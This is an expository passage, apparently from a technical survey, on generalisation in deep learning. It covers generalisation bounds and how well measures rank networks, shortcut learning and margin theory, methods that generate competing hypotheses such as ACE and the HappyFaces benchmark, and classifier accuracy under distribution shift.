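The bound is about five times the randomised network's test error, but it is still informative and correctly fails for random labels. It is less useful for choosing between networks. Of the six networks trained on true labels, the one with three hidden layers had the lowest test error but the second-highest bound, although the differences in test error were small. The bound also doesn't cover the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is part of later work on useful bounds for trained networks that doesn't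 require modifying them.

### Scoring a ranking

Jiang and colleagues tested only whether a measure ranks networks in the right order, so a bound far above 100% could still do well. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser (the variant of gradient descent). Each of these seven settings had three values, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated this experiment five times, and once on the SVHN house numbers.

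The researchers trained each network until its loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that never reached it. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it often could not reach the target loss.

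The score is again Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

Suppose three networks differ only in their dropout rate.

| Dropout | Generalisation gap | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 5 |
| 0.25 | 17 points | 7 |
| 0.5 | 14 points | 3 |

A higher value should go with a larger gap. This holds for the first and third networks and for the second and third, but not for the first and second. Two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Replacing the 7 with 700 would not change τ. Values of 3, 5 and 7 from top to bottom would give τ = −1, because the measure would rank every pair backwards.

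Computing τ over all 2,187 networks at once can reward a measure for tracking a single setting. In this experiment, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within each group of three networks that differed in only one setting, as in the example. They averaged the results over the 729 groups for each setting, then over the seven settings. The measure that tracks only depth scores 0.11 on this average.

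### Which measures ranked networks backwards

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The two bounds and the spectral measure use zero as the reference point, not the initial weights. The last row shows how well the true gaps rank the networks after adding random noise to the gaps with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Measure | All networks at once | Average over settings | Depth only | Dropout only |
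|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, changes proportional to weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, worst-case changes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, random changes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
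| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0.00 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| True gap with noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Proportional sharpness was the best measure, and it had a higher averaged score than the true generalisation gap with noise added. The score for sharpness was about the same on SVHN. The path norm also had a positive score for every setting.

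The number of weights and the VC dimension ranked networks backwards because deeper and wider networks generalised better. The spectral bound ranked them backwards for all seven settings, only partly because its product of layer norms grows with depth. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the product with a form that grows much more slowly as layers are added, the score for depth rose to 0.91, but the average over settings was still −0.22.

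Norms can also be misleading when networks differ in dropout. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap, but it also increased the norms, which should indicate a more complex network. Distance from initialisation ranked networks backwards for similar reasons, even among those trained without weight decay. This counts against theories that solutions closer to the starting point generalise better.

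Tighter bounds were not necessarily better predictors. The PAC-Bayes bound with worst-case changes is always looser than the one with random changes, but it ranked networks better. Proportional sharpness, which is not a bound, did better than both. Jiang and colleagues also computed conditional mutual information, the basis of the later contest's score. The spectral bound did well on this test because mutual information does not depend on the direction of a relationship, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards can still score highly.

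### Worst cases instead of averages

An average can hide cases in which a measure always fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should hold under all the conditions it is meant to explain, and should be judged by its worst result.

They trained networks with five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training set sizes, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ran each combination ten times, for 10,000 runs in total. They then compared combinations that differed in one setting, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3 with everything else equal. Pairing each of the ten runs of one combination with each of the ten runs of the other gave 100 comparisons per change. The sign error is the share of comparisons in which a measure predicts the wrong direction, weighted towards the clearer differences.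 Random guessing would give 0.5.

Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was too small to distinguish from chance with 10,000 test images. Jiang and colleagues had kept these comparisons. Only 328 of the 4,000 possible comparisons between different widths remained, because width had so little effect on the error.

For every one of the 24 measures they tested, there was at least one change for which the measure predicted the wrong direction every time. The results were better for some kinds of change than for others:

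- **Training set size:** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the error. Some products of layer norms grew with more data, mostly in small, shallow networks. This resembles the growing bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter found on MNIST.
- **Depth:** Many measures failed for most changes. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure worked when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted every change of depth correctly.
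- **Width:** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 1, even after the noise filter.
- **Learning rate:** Measures based on norms did better than the others.

In a separate test, they fitted a single straight line to predict the gap from each measure, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures were among the best. Both families had also done well on average in the earlier study, so they seem to carry information about the gap, even though neither is reliable under every change.

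The two studies got different results for depth on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted its effect well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most of the networks in the first study used dropout and none in the second did, so a measure's success may depend on such choices.

### Similar test error, very different values

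A norm can predict error without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, whose error bound can depend on the norm of its learned weights. Multiplying the weights by ten after training changes the bound but not the classifications. The norm is informative only because training produces small weights when the data have a wide margin.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how easily such a relationship breaks when the training procedure changes. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on sets of 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They compared two common optimisers. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight.

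| Optimiser | Learning rate | Approximate path norm | Trend as the training set grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.01 | 100,000 at first | fell steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.1 | changed direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at first | fell by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the output margin did not remove the problem.

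The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all the training data. With a learning rate of 0.01, it slowly declined under momentum but rose under Adam. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis increased the test error by giving a growing share of the training images wrong labels. As that share grew, the path norm moved in opposite directions at Adam learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, so it moved in the wrong direction for at least one of them.

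One probable cause is that the usual loss keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Optimisers differ in how much they increase the scores at this stage. Normalisation layers can also cancel changes in the scale of the weights. If such a layer rescales its inputs to a fixed spread, multiplying the weights before it by ten does not change the output. Zhang and Louis proved that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of the weights, a fixed learning rate can be replaced with an exponentially growing one if weight decay is adjusted to match. The weights then become much larger, but the network computes exactly the same function at every step.

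Jiang and colleagues had partly guarded against this problem by merging normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing their measures. Defenders of the measures can also reply that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because it affects which function a network learns, and two networks with similar test errors may have learned different functions. This reply does not work for the exponential learning rate, where the networks compute the same function by construction.

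A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis describe one PAC-Bayes measure as among the most reliable. It divides the squared size of the weights by the amount of noise they tolerate. Changing the optimiser shifted it only slightly. But with the architecture and settings fixed, it had nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed clearly and fell at different rates as the training set grew. The measure may help to compare networks trained on one dataset, but it does not reflect how difficult the dataset is.

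Zhang and Louis make a related criticism of the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022, which are among the tightest for deep networks. Most of the bound comes from the compressed network's training error, which is large and rises and falls with its test error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changes as the number of training images grows. The bounds still hold for the compressed networks, but they are weaker evidence about why the original networks generalise.

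### A bound based on functions

Zhang and Louis recommend measuring the functions that a network tends to compute rather than the size of its weights. They prefer to measure the probability p that a network with random weights fits every training label. If many settings of the weights fit those labels, p is relatively large.

The tighter PAC-Bayes bound shows why p is relevant. Let P be the distribution of the random weights, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to weights that fit the training data. The training error is then zero and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p), so the bound becomes

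average true error ≤ 1 − exp( −(ln(1/p) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

With 10,000 training images, δ = 0.01 and p = e^(−1000), the bound is about 9.6%. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the images with two classes, so for typical random labels p is at most about 2^(−10,000). The bound is then about 50%, the error rate of guessing.

In the experiments, this bound was fairly close to the test error. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and it followed the fall in error with more data and the rise with more wrong labels. It has several limits:

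- Zhang and Louis approximate p with a Gaussian process, which behaves like an infinitely wide network. This leaves out the learning of new internal features, which can be important for some tasks.
- The bound depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser or most other training settings. It therefore cannot show which of two training procedures gives a better network.
- It applies to random weights that fit the data, not to the particular network a developer has trained.
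- They computed it only for versions of the datasets with two classes.

They call it a calibration tool, not an oracle. It is stable partly because it ignores the training procedure, which the other measures were meant to help explain.

### Why no bound is tight in every case

Better proofs might tighten many existing bounds, but only up to a limit. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers every way of estimating true error from the training set and the trained classifier alone. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, no such estimate can be accurate for all training procedures and data distributions. Each is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in at least 49% of the combinations the paper considers.

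Such a number can arise in a simple case. Suppose a class can shatter a set of equally likely inputs, the training data cover half of them, and a classifier fits all the training labels. On the other half, the classifier may match every true label because the training procedure's bias suits the task. If the true labels there are instead unrelated to its outputs, it gets about half of them wrong, for a total error of 25%. The classifier and training set can be identical in both situations, so any estimate based only on them must be the same. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 12.5%, is still 12.5 points off in both.

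The condition on size is easy to meet, since even the network with one layer of 512 hidden units has a VC dimension at least twelve times the number of CIFAR-10 training images.

An estimate can also take the training procedure into account, which helps in trivial cases. For example, if a procedure ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if a procedure learns certain rich families of tasks well, no bound for it can be tight for every distribution. One such family is the parity rules, which take the exclusive or of a fixed subset of the input digits. If a procedure learns enough of these rules, no estimate of its error can always be accurate to within 25 percentage points.

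Gastpar and colleagues argue that their first theorem covers spectral bounds, path norms and most PAC-Bayes measures of flatness, but acknowledge that others may disagree about which bounds it covers. The theorem doesn't rule out a bound that is tight for particular kinds of data and training procedures, or a measure that usually ranks image classifiers correctly. But a bound presented as tight needs assumptions about the data or the training procedure, and they note that many bounds are published without suitable ones.

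Labelled examples kept out of training avoid the limit because they supply information that the classifier and training set lack. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, 10,000 test images gave upper bounds only about half a percentage point above the original networks' measured test errors. For the network with one layer of 600 units, the bound was about 2.3%, while the PAC-Bayes bound for its randomised version was 16.1%. However, such a test does not explain why the network generalises.

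## Shortcuts, and why a large margin can favour them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. A classifier that uses one can still pass a held-out test drawn from the training distribution. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier can do well by using the ground to tell them apart, but it may mislabel a cow in a desert.

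### Coloured digits and birds on the wrong background

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test in which the shortcut reverses. They gave the MNIST digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched the label of a random quarter of the images. Someone who read every digit correctly would be right about the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green according to its label, but swapped the colours in 20% of one part of the training data, 10% of the other part and 90% of the test images.

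| Classifier | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy with colour reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relationship with the label in every part of the training data. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part and 90% in the other, while the digit agreed 75% of the time in both. The method worked well on this data, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an equally simple case in which the method's practical version does worse than standard training.

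The network's use of colour is easy to explain, because colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did. Shortcuts are harder to explain when the intended feature is sufficient. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created such a case, the Waterbirds dataset, by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The bird always determines the label. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

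A ResNet-50 trained to classify birds fitted every training image and labelled 97.3% of in-distribution test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, a network that classified hair colour scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The in-distribution generalisation gap was small on average but large for some groups.

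Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. With ordinary regularisation, this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, because the networks already fitted nearly every image in every group. With much stronger weight decay, it rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Under standard training, the same weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 37.8%, because the networks no longer fitted the rare groups. Training on the worst group requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and label every training image for it.

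### A shortcut with a larger margin

An example shows how a large margin can favour a shortcut. Let y be 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. Each input has two features, a true feature equal to y and a shortcut equal to 3y, so every positive case is at (1, 3) and every negative case at (−1, −3).

A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) gives a positive case the score w₁ + 3w₂. If we scale the weights so that this score is 1, the distance from each training example to the boundary is 1 divided by the length of the weight vector. The classifier with the largest margin therefore has the shortest weight vector.

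| Classifier | Weights | Margin | Score for a positive case at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut only | (0, 0.33) | 3 | −1 |
| Largest margin | (0.1, 0.3) | 3.16 | −0.8 |

When the shortcut flips (last column), the largest-margin classifier computes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and gives the wrong label. It relies on the shortcut only because the shortcut has larger values. If both features were equal to y, the largest-margin classifier would weight them equally, and its score in the flipped case would be 0.

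A single counterexample in the training data changes the result. If the training set contains a positive case at (1, −3), the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that does so is (1, 0), so the classifier no longer uses the shortcut. The Waterbirds training set has 56 counterexamples of one kind alone, so this example does not yet explain why the network failed.

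### Why a few counterexamples are not enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this puzzle in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using tasks that should be easy because a linear classifier can label every input correctly from the true features alone. The shortcut has only two values in training and, within each class, is independent of the true features. They found two causes of failure, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

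A geometric skew arises when the true features are weaker in some examples than in others. Suppose some birds are partly hidden. Among thousands of images with the usual background, the hardest has a true feature of only 0.2, which puts it at (0.2, 3). The few images with the opposite background all happen to show the bird clearly, which puts them at (1, −3). The negative class mirrors these points.

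A classifier that uses only the true feature now needs the weights (5, 0), which have a margin of 0.2. The weights (1.67, 0.22) also fit all the training examples and have a margin of 0.59, the largest possible. But with these weights, a partly hidden bird on the unusual background, at (0.2, −3), scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier with the larger margin gets it wrong.

Real images seem to have this geometry. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating the classes by their true features took longer weight vectors as the number of examples grew. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they do not prove it. Let q be the length needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. If the shortcut has the values 1 and −1, its weight in the largest-margin classifier satisfies

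1 − 2√q ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/q − 1.

With q = 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut then lowers the score of a typical positive case by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the decision if the score was 1. If the counterexamples are nearly as hard to fit as the whole training set, q is close to 1 and the shortcut weight must be close to 0.

A statistical skew comes from gradient descent and can occur even when the largest-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. In the earlier example, the true feature is always y. Suppose the shortcut is 3y in 90% of the training examples and −3y in the rest. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the weights towards the average of y times the input. This average is 1 for the true feature and 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 for the shortcut. With weights of (1, 2.4), a positive case with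 a flipped shortcut scores 1 − 7.2 = −6.2 and is misclassified.

Later steps correct the error on the training examples, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the true features' contribution, falls only in proportion to 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million. The decline is also slower when the shortcut is more reliable. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD favours a shortcut in another simple model.

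To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of the same images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition does not move any point, so it cannot create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated images still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

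In another experiment, the researchers tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, without regard to the label. When they tinted all the test images green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the fall to a correlation, invisible to a person, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. Checking only whether tint predicted the label would not have revealed this shortcut.

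### Training for even margins

A positive weight on the shortcut does not necessarily cause errors, because the true features can outweigh it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this point against the earlier theory, which also used linear models with more weights than examples. They found a worse failure in a linear model with fewer weights than examples.

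Each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 features. The true feature was 1 or −1. The shortcut was 10 or −10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 features were random noise. Standard training produced a classifier that fitted every training example. On new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of the new examples whose shortcut matched the label and on about 30% of the others. It had fitted the training examples whose shortcut disagreed with the label by using the noise specific to those examples, which doesn't help with new ones.

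Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the true feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, there are enough noise features, and the shortcut is large enough. They propose training for even output margins across examples instead. In the example with features y and ±3y, the score for the correct label is w₁ + 3w₂ when the shortcut matches and w₁ − 3w₂ when it doesn't, so the two are equal only if w₂ = 0. They also proved that, on their own 300-feature task with more examples than features, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the true feature.

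The usual loss keeps falling as any margin grows, so it does not encourage uniform margins. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that rise again once the margin is large. One mirrors the usual loss around a chosen margin u, so margins of u + 1 and u − 1 have the same loss. Another, an existing method called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group when no training or validation example had a label for the shortcut. In CivilComments, the classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary classifier to guess which examples are exceptions, then use those guesses to train a second classifier.

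| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| Four even-margin losses | 74.5–78.7 | 70.3–76.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four new losses beat every other method on all three datasets, although each figure is an average of only two training runs. When the researchers chose the training settings using shortcut labels on the validation examples, standard training improved to 72.8% on CelebA and the new losses reached 79.4% to 82.8%. The two-stage methods also did better with these labels, and on CivilComments Just Train Twice matched the best of the new losses.

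Results from standard training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both keep the margins from growing, and so have a similar effect to the loss functions they propose. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports that high learning rates help when the intended feature fully determines the label.

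Making the margins even helps only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. The first version of the worked example had none, and the weights (0.1, 0.3) already give every training example a score of 1 for its correct label. The theorem also assumes that the true feature is equally strong in every example, which isn't the case for the partly hidden birds. When a model has more weights than examples, as most networks do, many solutions can have even margins. Only the experiments give evidence that training then finds a good one.

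### Generating several hypotheses

If the shortcut and the true feature agree on every labelled example, the labels do not determine which one the designer meant. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI proposes that the system should then produce several classifiers that fit the labels and ask a person to choose between them. This is part of what he calls concept extrapolation, extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one.

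Leask, Armstrong and Gorman illustrated the idea by recreating an old story about a faulty tank detector. They fine-tuned an image model on photographs of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, and it learned to detect brightness. Using unlabelled photographs with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, their algorithm found a second classifier that also fitted the original labels but detected tanks. The photographs on which the two classifiers disagreed most made the difference clear. The post did not explain the algorithm, and a commenter who asked for technical details was referred to a forthcoming paper.

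Aligned AI also released a public test, HappyFaces, with the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and all the other faces have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word. An algorithm must produce one classifier for expressions and one for words, without being told which features to look for.

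The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 75%, because one would always be right and the other half the time. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict, and the task becomes harder as this rate falls. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

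Some readers doubted that this was a new problem. A commenter named Koen thought the definition of concept extrapolation described the known problem of robustness to distributional change, but the benchmark tested sorting unlabelled data into groups. An algorithm could divide the images into four clusters, use the labels to identify the two clusters in which face and word agree, and give the other two clusters opposite labels. The two ways of assigning those opposite labels produce the two required classifiers.

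This objection seems right about the benchmark. The unlabelled images already contain the new combinations, whereas a classifier in use may be given a combination that nobody has collected. The four clusters also allow more than two rules, since "happy only if both face and word are happy" and "happy if either is" fit the labelled images too. Koen noted that an algorithm prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

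Another reader asked what would stop entrants from cropping the images to separate the words from the faces. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of the features. Koen pointed out that customers would want a safety product to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI answered that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring, in which an algorithm helps engineers notice when features in a deployed model's inputs no longer occur together. Koen accepted this description. On this reading, the novelty lies more in asking a person which concept was intended than in the learning problem.

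*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described a detailed method. It trains two classifiers on the labelled data. In each batch of unlabelled inputs, it finds those on which the classifiers are most likely to disagree, and trains both to be more confident in their conflicting answers. The user sets a minimum for how often the two concepts disagree.

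This setting has a large effect. In tests on six datasets with complete shortcuts, ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but became less accurate as the mix rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis, an earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), worked best at a mix rate of 50%, because it trains the classifiers to give statistically independent answers. Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match each classifier to its concept. In practice, the person would have to do this matching.

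Such methods also depend on the model they start from. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard datasets. The best choice varied with the unlabelled data, and generating more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

### Rules that use few features

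The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues gives a condition under which a single learned rule is safe to use on a new distribution. Let f be the true rule and h a learned rule, each of which uses at most k of the n available features. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules that the learner can apply to any k chosen features. The theorem requires

m ≥ C · ((d + k · log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples, for some constant C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such h that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same limit holds on any new distribution that matches the training distribution on A, the set of features used by h or f or both. All other features can change in any way.

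The proof adds one step to the classic bound. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so if these have the same joint distribution in training and in use, the probability of a disagreement is also the same. The term k · log n appears because the relevant features are not known in advance.

The set A must include the features of h because h may use an irrelevant feature that was constant in training, as the XOR rule uses the red pixel. It must also include the features of f because h may leave out the true feature. Suppose that h uses only the background and f only the bird, and that half the images have a water background both in training and in use. The two distributions then match perfectly on the feature h uses. But if bird and background always match in training and are paired at random in use, h is wrong half the time in use.

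This example also shows why the joint distribution matters. The shortcut fails when the combinations of birds and backgrounds change, even if each bird and each background is as common as before. A limit of one feature would exclude the weights (0.1, 0.3) in the worked example, but it would allow both the shortcut-only classifier and the correct one. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of features that must stay the same, but it does not identify the intended ones.

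A more general version of the theorem allows the distributions to differ on A. It requires that any event with probability at least ε in use had at least r times that probability in training, and the number of training examples needed grows by a factor of about 1/r. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If they made up 25% of the images in use, r could be at most 0.047 for a rule that relied on the background, so the theorem would require more than 21 times as many examples. With a complete shortcut, some combinations never appear in training, so r is zero for them and the theorem gives no guarantee.

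Users cannot fully check the condition because they do not know which features the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues did not check it in their test on incomes in California and Texas. They compared the states one feature at a time, which can miss changes in how features combine. Accuracy in Texas was 81.7% when the classifier used 8 columns of data, and it rose at first as the classifier used more. Accuracy began to fall after about 101 columns, roughly where the classifier started to use columns that differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association between sparsity and performance, not as a verification of the theorem.

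The theorem also assumes that the inputs come divided into meaningful features, but no small set of pixels in a photograph represents "bird". Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, which a network's first layer could compute. They leave open how to find such rules efficiently and what role the maximum margin plays in out-of-distribution generalisation.

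## Do the measures still predict accuracy when the inputs change?

Jiang and colleagues, and most researchers who followed them, judged generalisation measures by how well the measures predict accuracy on new images from the training distribution. The simplest predictor of accuracy after a distribution shift is accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set, which developers usually already know. A more elaborate measure is useful only if it improves on the prediction made from test accuracy alone.

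### New test sets from the old recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this predictor under about the smallest shift they could arrange. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection and matched the keywords behind each class, and two of the researchers labelled the images under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check them, as the original team had done.

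| Classifier | Original test accuracy (%) | New test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Chance cannot explain the drops, because it shifts accuracy measured on 10,000 images by only about one percentage point either way. One remaining explanation was that the original scores were too high, because researchers had chosen their designs by results on the same test images for almost ten years. The other was that the new images differed systematically from the old ones, despite the care taken to match them.

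Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing many classifiers. If repeated tuning had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. They lost the least. In percentages, the results lay close to two straight lines:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Since both slopes are above 1, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with more than one extra point on the new ones. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so the original test accuracy was a good guide to which classifier would do better on the new images, but it predicted poorly how often each would be right. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

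### The accuracy line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, including nearest-neighbour methods, random forests, convolutional networks and transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy.

A straight line relating the two accuracies as percentages cannot hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula, for example, gives a new accuracy of about −5% for a classifier with an original accuracy of 40%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which converts a probability into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so a gain of one percentage point changes the rescaled value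 more near 100% than near 50%. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the rescaled accuracies.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | images of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | the re-collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
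| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | photographs from other cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | the same, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Classifiers that differed in size, regularisation, amount of training data or length of training still fell on the same line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy after the shift. Where such a line holds, improving ordinary test accuracy also improves accuracy after the shift, and other measures can add little to the ranking of classifiers. But the slope and height of the line differ from one shift to another, and finding them takes labelled examples from the new distribution.

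### Where the line breaks

The line does not always appear. In Camelyon17, a classifier has to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on the new one. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, notably random (Gaussian) noise.

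Even a clear line can hide failures on some of the inputs. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 new images. On 250 of them, the first gets 245 right and the second 175. On the other 750, the first gets 450 right and the second 480. The first classifier is more accurate overall, with 695 right to the second's 655, although it is less accurate on the group that makes up three quarters of the images.

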